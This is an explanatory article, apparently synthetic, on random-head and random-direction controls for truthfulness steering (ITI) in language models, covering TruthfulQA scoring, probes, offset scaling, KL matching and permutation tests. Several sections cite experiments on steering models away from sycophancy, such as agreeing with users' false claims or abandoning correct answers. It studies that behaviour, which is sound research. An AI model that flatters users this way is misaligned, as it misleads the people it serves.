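# Random-head and random-direction controls for truthfulness steering in language models

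## How truthfulness steering works and what its controls test

Truthfulness steering changes a language model's answers without retraining it. It adds fixed vectors to some of the model's internal activations as the model writes, and well-chosen vectors make more of the answers true. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, inference-time intervention (ITI), which changes only a few dozen of the model's attention heads, which are small components of the model. ITI raised the main truthfulness score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

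A gain like this does not by itself show that the researchers have found where the model represents truth. Any strong enough push on those heads might make the model more cautious, or the same method might work on randomly chosen heads. Researchers test these possibilities by repeating the intervention with random heads or random directions and measuring how much of the gain remains. This tests specificity, the degree to which the effect depends on the chosen heads or direction and would not follow from any comparable disturbance.

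Most of the numbers below are 2023 results on LLaMA-7B, a small early model from Meta that is weak by current standards. They matter because the controls began with those experiments, but they don't show how truthful current models are. The method is still in use. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses ITI as a baseline for a newer steering technique, and *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compares its own method with ITI on LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

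### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In LLaMA-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it back to them, so a token's vector is a running sum of its original encoding and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

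Every layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, which handles each token separately. Only the heads move information between tokens. Each head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Each head produces a vector of 128 numbers, which a matrix expands to 4,096 numbers before the layer adds it to the stream.

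Textbook descriptions usually stack the heads' outputs and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as computing each head's contribution separately and adding them up. An experimenter can therefore alter one head's output without changing the other 31 in its layer, and so test which heads to steer.

### TruthfulQA and its scores

ITI needs examples of true and false answers, which Li and colleagues took from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). This benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. Lin and colleagues tried out questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it reliably got right, which left 437. They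 used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test. The best model of the time gave true answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones, but that trend has since reversed. In January 2025, Lin and colleagues noted in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the top scorers are now often the most capable models.

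The main task is to answer each question in about one sentence. The True score is the share of answers that assert nothing false. "No comment" therefore counts as true, and a model could score 100% by declining every question, so Lin and colleagues also score whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The Info score is the share of informative answers, and the main metric in the ITI work is the product, True × Info. Unsteered LLaMA-7B gave 31.6% true answers and 96.7% informative ones, for a product of about 30.5%.

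The product True × Info equals the share of answers that are both true and informative only if the two properties are independent, and they often are not. It overstates that share for a model whose true answers are mostly refusals. The best model in the 2021 tests gave 58% true answers, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, while another 42% were false and informative. Its Info score was therefore 63% and its True × Info about 37%, well above the 21% that a user would care about.

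Human judges are expensive, so most studies rely on GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues trained on human verdicts (a second one judges informativeness). Its verdicts matched human ones on 90–96% of answers from models excluded from its training data. Li and colleagues compared automated and human verdicts on their own outputs and found that the automated ones slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. They saw no sign of bias towards steered answers. Later work often uses a different judge. *The Truth Stays in the Family*, for example, uses GPT-5.1, which scores each answer between 0 and 1. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a control is most informative when the same judge scores both the steered and the control answers.

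A second task, the multiple-choice version known as MC1, does not use judges. The experimenter computes the probability that the model assigns to one true answer and to each of four or five false ones, and the model scores a point if the true answer has the highest probability. Unsteered LLaMA-7B scored a point on 25.7% of questions. However, MC1 does not measure what a model writes, and a model can rank the true answer above every listed false one but still write a different false answer.

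### Probes, and the gap that motivated the method

Li and colleagues split TruthfulQA's reference answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They fed each pair to LLaMA-7B and recorded every head's output at the last token, where the head has access to the whole question and answer. This gave them 1,024 datasets, one per head, each with 5,918 vectors of 128 numbers.

On each dataset they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Each probe multiplies the 128 activations by 128 learned weights, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is true. They fitted each probe on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best probe, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.

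Li and colleagues put chance accuracy at 50%, but TruthfulQA has more false answers than true ones. In IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a notebook that reruns the procedure on LLaMA-7B, the training questions yield 2,539 true and 3,252 false pairs, so a probe that always predicted "false" would score about 56%. The order of the heads also looks uncertain. Li and colleagues' best head is not in IBM's top ten, whether heads are numbered from zero or from one. IBM's best head reached 79.7%, but its second and tenth are only a percentage point apart (77.2% and 76.2%), so small differences in data split or text format could easily reorder them.

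Li and colleagues designed ITI to close a gap between what a probe could detect and how the model answered. A probe on one head could tell true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, yet the same model answered only about 30% of the questions truthfully. (The ITI paper's introduction calls this a 40% difference, but the two figures are more than 50 points apart.) They took this as a sign that the model in some sense "knows" more than it tells.

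The two numbers measure different tasks. The probe classifies pre-written answers as true or false, so random guessing would get half of them right, whereas the model has to write its own answer to a question designed to mislead it. *Inside-Out* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by measuring how often a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, first using the model's output probabilities and then using its intermediate computations. A gap remains, with an average relative size of 40%, so the general idea is better supported than the original numbers.

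Some of what the ITI probes detect could well be style rather than truth. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, trained a classifier on six surface features of TruthfulQA answers, such as word count, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. Without access to the questions, the classifier identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. The audit used the newer two-option version of the benchmark, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 83.3%.

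The information may also reach the output and get lost only at the very end. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model said YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own preference for YES over NO separated them nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.89. This preference was stronger for valid conclusions but never dropped low enough to yield a NO. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. ITI might have a similar effect, because a constant push could move such a threshold, but the paper did not test ITI, and yes-or-no logic questions differ greatly from TruthfulQA.

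Even a probe that reads truth may be finding information in a model's activations that the model never uses to produce its output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, identifies this as a main limitation. Because probe accuracy is a correlation, testing whether a head's activations affect the answers requires changing them and observing what the model does.

### From probe to offset

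ITI steers the K heads with the highest probe accuracy, called the probe-selected heads. Li and colleagues chose K = 48, a little under 5% of the heads, after searching over settings on 81 of the questions.

Li and colleagues need a direction for each head they steer. They tried the probe's weight vector and the mean-difference direction, which worked better and became the default. The mean-difference direction, which they call "mass mean shift", points from the head's average activation over all false answers to its average over all true answers. Scaled to length one, it is θ. They then measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and define the strength α as the number of standard deviations to move. This makes a given strength comparable between heads with large and small activations. The offset, the vector that ITI adds to the head's output, is ασθ.

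Write $x_l$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, $a_l^h$ for the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $Q_l^h$ for the matrix that expands the head's 128 numbers to 4,096. Leaving out the multilayer perceptron, the steered layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\left(a_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right),$$

where θ is zero for every head outside the top K. The program repeats the addition for each new token until the answer is complete. Multiplying out the bracket separates the ordinary computation from the intervention:

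$$x_{l+1} = \underbrace{x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h a_l^h}_{\text{unsteered layer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma_l^h\, Q_l^h \theta_l^h}_{\text{constant}}$$

Nothing in the last term depends on the text. However many heads ITI steers in a layer, the effect is to add one constant vector to the stream there. Li and colleagues point out that one can store this vector in the model's weights as a bias term, at almost no computing cost. (The two versions may differ slightly in practice. A bias acts on every token, including those of the question, whereas IBM steers only the tokens after the prompt.)

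The steering vector is the same whether the question concerns cracked mirrors or Californian marriage law, so it cannot contain the answer to either. It can only make the model more likely to give some answers that it could already produce. A gain in measured truthfulness might therefore come from a shift towards truth, but it might equally come from a shift towards caution or a drier, more literal style.

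The shift is also very large, since Li and colleagues chose α = 15. If a head's activations for true and false answers formed two equal bell curves, a probe accuracy of 83.3% would put their centres about two standard deviations apart. A shift of 15 standard deviations moves the activation far past the typical true answer, into a region that ordinary text would almost never produce. It would therefore be useful to know what an equally large shift in some other direction does.

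When asked what happens if you walk under a ladder, unsteered LLaMA-7B replied, "You will have bad luck." With ITI, it replied, "Nothing happens if you walk under a ladder." ITI worked well on the 22 questions about superstitions, changing eight answers from false to true and none from true to false. Elsewhere the change was less impressive. When asked which is the only company that lets you save money and live better, the unsteered model named AAA, while the steered model replied, "I have no comment," which counts as an improvement in the True score. The standard prompt, which precedes every question with or without steering, includes an instruction to give that reply unless completely certain.

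Li and colleagues also compute two metrics on ordinary web text to track how steering affects the model's general behaviour. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so a rise means that steering has damaged its basic competence. KL divergence measures how far steering moves the next-token probabilities from their original values, and is zero when nothing has changed. With only 5% of the questions to learn from, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.48 and produced a KL divergence of 0.40. Both metrics also help in judging controls. A random push that hardly moves the KL divergence has disturbed the model much less than ITI did, so it may not be a comparable control.

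### The question behind each comparison

The random-direction control keeps the probe-selected heads but replaces θ with a randomly drawn vector, to test whether any push at these heads would work as well. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of baseline to test "whether any directional perturbation has comparable effects". It steers two newer models, Gemma-3 and Llama 3.2, away from giving up correct answers when a user objects. In the original ITI experiment, the random direction barely changed the score, which is evidence that disturbance alone does not produce the gain. This does not establish that θ represents truth, because a direction that encoded caution or literal-mindedness would also beat a random one on this benchmark.

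The random-head control steers randomly chosen heads but computes their directions by the usual method. Li and colleagues did not run it in 2023; their nearest comparison was steering all the heads at once. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran it on Alpaca. They drew 16 of the 1,024 heads at random, computed a mean-difference direction for each from the same labelled answers, and compared the result with steering 16 probe-selected heads. Because the directions for both sets of heads draw on the same data, the comparison tests whether the choice of heads matters.

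Wang and Veitch point out that at a head whose activations barely separate true from false answers, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise. If steering fails there, the cause could be a poor offset rather than the wrong head. They therefore also tested offsets trained by optimising the model's answers directly, without using activation averages. Random heads did much worse than selected heads with mean-difference offsets, but often did just as well with trained ones.

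Few-shot prompting puts a handful of questions with good answers into the prompt for the model to imitate, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Comparing ITI with few-shot prompting tests whether ITI's gain is large by ordinary standards, but doesn't test specificity. ITI could pass both random controls and still achieve only what a few examples in the prompt would. When Li and colleagues allowed each method 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, prompting alone scored higher than ITI alone.

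## Choosing and scaling random directions

In a random-direction control, it is hard to decide how far to push along each random direction. Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's True × Info score by almost twelve points by steering along the mean difference, and by less than one point by steering along random directions. But the random pushes also disturbed the model far less, so the two conditions differed in the size of the push as well as its direction.

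### Running the control

For each selected head, researchers can draw 128 numbers independently from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This makes every direction in the head's 128-dimensional space equally likely. Drawing each number uniformly between −1 and 1 would favor directions towards the corners of a cube, because the cube extends farther in those directions.

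*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this recipe for a control on Qwen3-4B. The random vectors had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the learned direction, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The typical size of such a cosine is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. In a 128-dimensional head it is about 0.09, so a random direction overlaps slightly more with θ than in the Qwen3-4B experiment, and the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative.

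The next step is to measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's recorded activations along the random direction. The offset is the random unit vector multiplied by ασ, as in ITI. Li and colleagues don't describe how they drew their random vectors, but they give the size of the offset as 20 standard deviations, which fits this procedure.

Each direction needs its own steering strength α. A strength that suits the mean difference might be too weak for another direction, or strong enough to degrade the model's answers, and that direction would then look less effective than it is. Li and colleagues therefore searched a grid of strengths separately for each direction. The search should use questions outside the test set, because otherwise the best of several strengths will look better than no steering by chance, even for a direction with no real effect on truthfulness.

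For the final comparison, they found the directions on half of TruthfulQA, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

| Direction | α | True × Info (%) | True (%) | MC1 (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
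| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

The random arm gained 0.7 points, or about six questions out of 817, while the mean difference gained 11.8. Scores vary between runs, but by less than the gap between the two arms. The directions rank in the same order on MC1. The mean difference did best here at α = 20, while Li and colleagues' default of 15 was a compromise between performance and side effects.

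Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a truth direction without using labels. It takes pairs of answers, one true and one false, and finds a direction along which the two answers in each pair get opposite, confident classifications. The method doesn't identify which end of the direction is true, so Li and colleagues used labels to decide. The resulting direction scored 2.2 points above the random direction but well below the mean difference.

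### Why the best classifying direction steers badly

Steering along the probe's weight vector gained only 4.3 points. This is more surprising, because the probe's estimate that an answer is true rises fastest in that direction.

Li and colleagues explain this with two elongated Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The best straight cut between the clouds classifies 82.5% of the points correctly. This cut need not be at right angles to the line joining the clouds' centres, so the direction that best separates the clouds can differ from the direction from one centre to the other. A cut perpendicular to the best one still classifies 70.5% of the points correctly, so information about the class isn't confined to a single direction.

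An invented example shows how much the two directions can differ. Suppose two equally large clouds have centres 3 units apart horizontally and 1 unit apart vertically, and each cloud has a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. The mean difference is (3, 1), which is mostly horizontal. But the clouds overlap heavily along the horizontal axis, so the best classifier gives that axis less weight. It divides each component of the mean difference by its variance and gets (1/3, 1), which is mostly vertical. This classifier is right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for one that uses the mean difference.

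The cosine between these two directions is 0.6, so moving a point 10 units along the classifier's direction moves it 6 units towards the other centre and 8 units sideways. The sideways movement doesn't make the point more like the other class, and in a language model it could disturb something unrelated.

ITI's scaling by σ adds to the problem. In this example σ is about 3.3 along the mean difference and 1.6 along the classifier's direction, because fitting a good classifier favours directions with little spread. At equal α, the push along the classifier's direction is therefore only about half as long, and it moves activations only 30% as far towards the other centre. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes a related problem, in which a classifier's vector points roughly the right way but is much too short.

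The KL divergence in Li and colleagues' experiment was much lower for probe weights (0.06) than for the mean difference (0.27). Their table doesn't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the shorter push. However, the grid search selected an α of 15 for the probe weights even though larger values were available, which suggests that pushing harder didn't help.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, separated direction from size by comparing directions at equal KL. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and built a whole family of directions between the two extremes:

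$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance of the activations, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When λ is small, $w_\lambda$ fully accounts for the covariance, as a good classifier does. As λ grows, the covariance has less effect, and at very large values $w_\lambda$ points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference.

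For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best classifying directions had a fairly small λ and an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. But in steering tests on TruthfulQA, the best classifying direction shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did at equal KL, and no direction in the family clearly beat the mean difference. The classifying direction itself is therefore worse for steering, and a shorter push can't fully explain the gap. However, Sadeghi and Becker steered the residual stream with a single vector and measured answer probabilities, whereas Li and colleagues had the model write answers.

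Real probes also diverge from the mean difference, by more than in the invented example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weight vectors of 150 probes for 25 tasks with a vector almost identical to the mean difference. The median cosine was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also depended more on the training questions than the mean difference did. When the researchers trained each probe on five different subsets of the data, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference.

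This instability suggests another explanation, that probe weights are noisy estimates. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that the mean difference steered better overall than a direction adjusted for covariance, and they suspect that estimating the covariance takes many more examples than they had. Noise is probably a smaller problem for ITI, where each probe learns only 128 weights from thousands of labelled answers.

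### How unequal the pushes were

At α = 20, the mean difference produced 13.5 times the KL divergence of the random directions and raised cross-entropy by 0.25, compared with 0.03 for the random directions. Interventions with the same α can differ in strength for at least two reasons.

The same α can produce different KL in different directions, partly because σ differs between them. If a head's activations have an average variance of 0.04 per direction but 0.36 along θ, the standard deviation is 0.2 in a typical random direction and 0.6 along θ. At α = 20, the activation moves 20 × 0.2 = 4 units in the random direction and 20 × 0.6 = 12 units along θ. KL grows roughly with the square of a small push, so if the model were equally sensitive to both directions, the push along θ would produce nine times as much KL.

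Activations plausibly vary more along θ than along a typical direction. The gap between true and false answers adds variance along θ. The averages can also differ most in a direction where the activations already spread widely, as in the example of the two clouds.

The other difference arises when the offsets from many heads add up in the residual stream. For $n$ vectors,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i} v_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_{i} \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j .$$

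If the vectors are independent and random, the products in the last sum are negative as often as positive, so they average to zero. For n vectors of equal length, the total is then about √n times as long as one vector, or about 7 times for the offsets of 48 heads. If all 48 offsets pointed the same way in the stream, the total would be 48 times as long.

Even weak alignment among the truth offsets has a large effect. With an average cosine of 0.1 between them, the total is 16.5 times as long as a single offset, more than double the random figure. Combined with the hypothetical head above, this gives a total push of about 28 units for the random arm (4 × 6.9) and 198 for the mean difference (12 × 16.5), a sevenfold gap at the same heads and α. The calculation is simplified, because the offsets enter the stream at different layers and the matrices that expand them can stretch or shrink them.

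Li and colleagues saw the weak effect of random pushes as a sign that the model is robust. In their view, a push on one head hardly disrupts the model, but coordinated pushes on many heads can change a high-level tendency such as telling the truth. The arithmetic is compatible with this view, but it also suggests a simpler explanation, that the random pushes had little effect because they were shorter and largely cancelled one another.

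A control doesn't need to compensate for alignment between heads if the only question is whether truth directions beat arbitrary ones within ITI's own method, since that alignment may be part of what makes the truth directions special. But without compensation, the experiment can't show whether a large, coordinated push in some unrelated direction would also raise the score.

### Ways to match the pushes

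An experimenter can make the arms more equal in several ways, and each rules out a different explanation of the gain.

| Quantity to match | Explanation ruled out if the truth direction still wins |
|---|---|
| α, the number of standard deviations | Any push that is equally unusual for its own direction would work |
| Length of each head's offset | Any equally long push at these heads would work |
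| Length of the summed vector in each layer | The truth offsets win only because they add up while random ones cancel |
| KL divergence on unrelated text | Any push that disturbs the model's general predictions as much would work |
| Covariance of real activations | Any push along directions in which the activations normally vary would work |

ITI's own scaling matches the arms by number of standard deviations. This is a sensible default, since 20 standard deviations is an extreme shift in any direction, but the arms can still be unequal in all the ways described above.

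Matching offset lengths in the hypothetical head would mean stretching the random offset from 4 units to 12. The head's output normally varies little in that direction, so 12 units is 60 standard deviations, and the control might fail because an offset that large breaks the model.

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector may not have an equal effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that leave the output unchanged. If that share refers to squared length, as is usual in such calculations, the component that affects the output is only about 24–37% as long as the full vector.

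The length of the random vectors can also change how strong the control looks. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses random vectors of length one in one comparison and rescales them to the length of the real steering vectors in another. On MGSM, a test of grade-school maths in several languages, the rescaled random vectors scored 62.43 and the real ones 65.87. The real vectors scored higher in 10 of 12 languages, but the overall margin was modest.

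The experimenter can scale all the random offsets in a layer by one factor, chosen so that their sum is as long as ITI's constant vector for that layer. This compensates for cancellation within a layer, but random vectors from different layers can still cancel each other. A stricter version would also match the length of the total over all layers.

**KL divergence.** Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the clearest argument for matching KL. For a small push of length $c$ along a unit vector $v$,

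$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\;\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly small moves in each direction change the model's next-token probabilities. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$ and so change those probabilities by very different amounts. The gradient $\nabla s$ is the direction in which the score under study, $s$, rises fastest. Once the two vectors have equal KL, the remaining difference in their effect on $s$ depends on how closely each aligns with $\nabla s$.

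The experimenter picks neutral prompts unrelated to the test and, for each direction, searches for the strength that produces a target KL on those prompts. Luo and colleagues accept values between 0.09 and 0.11. They fix every strength before looking at the behaviour score so that they can't tune one arm to outperform the others.

The same formula can be used to roughly correct Li and colleagues' results for differences in KL. If the effect grows with the square root of KL, dividing each gain in True × Info by that root makes the directions more comparable. This gives about 23 for the mean difference, 18 for probe weights, 12 for contrast-consistent search and 5 for random directions. The order stays the same, but the random directions now have about a fifth of the mean difference's effect, up from 6% before the correction. These figures are very approximate because the random directions'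 gain is tiny, their KL has only one significant digit, and the formula holds only for small pushes.

By the same approximation, the random arm would have needed an α of about 73 to reach a KL of 0.27. A search could reasonably start there, but it would still need to measure KL at each strength.

Matching KL has two limits. Sadeghi and Becker point out that equal KL on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on the task. An experimenter who matches KL also cannot tune α separately for each arm to maximize its score. Running each arm at several strengths and plotting True × Info against KL makes it possible to compare the directions both at their best and at equal KL. The highest point of each curve shows that direction's best score, and a vertical line through the curves shows their scores at the same KL.

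**Covariance.** The experimenter can draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the head's real activations, so that they favour directions in which the activations vary a lot. Shuffling the true and false labels and recomputing the mean difference has nearly the same effect, because the difference between the means of two random groups is a random vector with that covariance. Label shuffling also repeats every other step of the method, so it can reveal a gain that the method produces without any information about truth.

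However, such vectors overlap more with θ. In the hypothetical head, θ accounts for 0.36 of a total variance of 5.12, or 7%. The typical cosine between θ and a random vector then rises from 0.09 to about 0.27, so the control contains some of the direction it is supposed to replace.

Researchers can also match the angle by which steering rotates the activation and vary the activation's length separately, as in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). This lets them tell whether an answer gets worse because the activation's direction changed or because the activation became too long.

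### What the matched controls found

The most direct comparisons of matched controls come from steering the residual stream at one layer with a single vector. This avoids offsets cancelling between heads, but it also means the results apply only indirectly to ITI.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran three controls on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The steering vectors were mean differences for seven behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy. For each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, Raj drew 20 random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, 20 vectors computed from shuffled labels, and 20 vectors matched to the steering vector by KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Every control averaged close to zero, and the highest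 average for any one model was 1.4 points, for the KL-matched vectors on Llama 2.

The three controls look equally weak on average, but they differ when individual draws are compared. Raj checked how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the control vectors. Across the four models combined, it did so most often against vectors of equal length (96% of cases), followed by vectors with equal KL (84%) and vectors from shuffled labels (72%). KL matching sometimes failed, most often on Mistral, where 18% of the random vectors never reached the target KL.

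Luo and colleagues found a much larger effect from random directions. They steered Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with users' false claims and compared their steering vector with 320 random directions at equal KL divergence. Disturbing the model in a random direction produced 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on average, although no random direction matched it.

The two experiments might disagree because they averaged their results differently. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted movement in the intended direction as a gain. If every disturbance made a model less sycophantic, that shift would count as a gain when Raj steered down and a loss when Raj steered up, and the two would cancel. Luo and colleagues averaged over one direction only, so the shift would show up in their result. It would also show up in a truthfulness experiment, where the steering is only meant to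 raise the score.

Other experiments confirm that steering along a random direction can have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, though the learned direction changed it much more. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions where the models' wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the learned direction raised the share of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction at equal KL raised it by 7, 9 and 1. On TruthfulQA, a strong enough random direction could therefore raise the True score just by making the model say "I don't know" more often.

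Luo and colleagues also tested how closely a vector has to resemble the real one to reproduce its effect. They compared 960 vectors at equal KL, including some from the directions in which activations vary most and some from label shuffling. Vectors whose cosine with the real one was near 0 produced 29% of its effect on average, those near 0.3 produced 73%, and those near 0.7 produced 91%. Four of the 320 vectors from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the real one, but all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. These results cover one behaviour in one model, but if truthfulness steering works similarly, many directions only loosely related to θ would produce most of its gain. A control with random directions would almost never include one of them, since a cosine of 0.3 is more than three times the typical value for a random direction even in a 128-dimensional head.

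## Repeating the random draw

Random directions differ in their effects even when the pushes are equally large, so a single random vector may be unusually weak or strong. Luo and colleagues tested 320 random directions and measured how far each one shifted the model's preference towards correcting the user. The average shift was 1.12, compared with 4.23 for their steering vector, but one random direction in 20 exceeded 2.35, and the strongest reached 2.78, about two-thirds of the steering vector's effect. If the effects follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about one direction in 15 shifted the preference away from correcting the user. A researcher who drew only one vector could have concluded that random pushes do nothing, or that they produce most of the steering vector's effect.

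For ITI, one draw is a full set of random vectors, one for each of the 48 heads, because the whole set produces a single score. The set has to stay the same for every token and every question, as ITI's own offsets do. Drawing new vectors at each token would make their effects partly cancel over the course of an answer, and the control would be too weak.

### What a given number of draws can show

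Suppose the truth direction were no better than a random one. Its score would then be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of itself and m random draws, so it would come first with probability 1/(m + 1). More generally, if b of the random draws score at least as high as the truth direction, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

This is the probability that the truth direction would rank so high if it were just another random draw.

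| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value | Chance that one more random draw falls outside the range so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 29% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 320 | 0.003 | 0.6% |

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the p-value should not be b/m, the plain share of random draws that did at least as well. That share is zero whenever no random draw does as well as the real result, however few draws there were, and using it produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a direction passes under b/m even if one random draw beats it, and a worthless direction does that well 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that (b + 1)/(m + 1) is a plain share if the real result counts as one of the draws, which explains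 the extra 1 in the numerator and denominator.

Percentiles from a small number of draws have the same problem. Raj's 97.5th percentiles each came from only 20 control vectors. A vector no better than the controls would beat all 20 once in 21 tries, so it would pass at least 4.8% of the time, not 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these comparisons as descriptive, not as significance tests. The real vectors passed far more often than 4.8% of the time, so the conclusion hardly depends on the exact threshold.

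Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more random draws. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws from each of three families of control vectors and wanted significance at 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no steering vector could have passed, however large its effect. They increased the number of draws to 320 per family, which lowered the minimum to about 0.009.

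The rank rule assumes that the random vectors went through the same steps as the truth direction. If a researcher tunes the steering strength for the truth direction but runs all the random draws at one fixed strength, the truth direction may rank first because of the tuning. The rule also ignores the size of the gap between scores. A truth direction that beats six random draws by 50 points gets the same p-value of 0.14 as one that beats them by half a point, although the first result is much more convincing. With few draws, the gap and the spread of the random scores are therefore worth reporting along with the rank.

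### Draws, splits and questions

Like new random vectors, a new split of the questions can change the result of a rerun. It changes which heads the probes select and which answers determine the mean differences, and this mostly affects the ITI arm. A different set of test questions would affect both arms, because TruthfulQA is only a sample of the misleading questions someone could ask. An error bar covers only what the researchers allowed to vary, so two error bars of the same length can cover different sources of variation.

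Li and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs with different random seeds. For True × Info they are 0.4 points for random directions, 1.1 for probe weights and 5.0 for ITI with the mean difference. (The table's heading promises percentages, but the entries, such as 0.0495 for ITI, appear to be fractions.)

They don't say what the seeds changed, but the unsteered model's results suggest that every seed produced a new split of the questions into halves. This model always chooses the most probable next token, so its answers should be identical in every run, yet its True score has a standard deviation of 0.000019. The 817 questions can't be divided equally, so if the final score averages the scores of the two halves, a question in the half with 408 counts slightly more than one in the half with 409. Reshuffling the halves would then move the average by about 0.00002. The close match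 also suggests that the entries are indeed fractions.

ITI's 5.0 points would then mostly reflect how much the method depends on which questions are used to choose its heads and directions. The 0.4 points for random directions probably include the effect of newly selected heads as well as new vectors, so the vectors alone are unlikely to account for more than 0.4 points.

ITI scored 42.3% against 31.2% for the random arm, a gap of 11.1 points, or 27 times the random arm's standard deviation. Five draws can't produce a p-value below 0.17, but the random scores vary so little that another draw at the same strength would be very unlikely to match ITI. These draws don't show whether stronger random vectors would do better, because the ones tested disturbed the model much less than ITI did.

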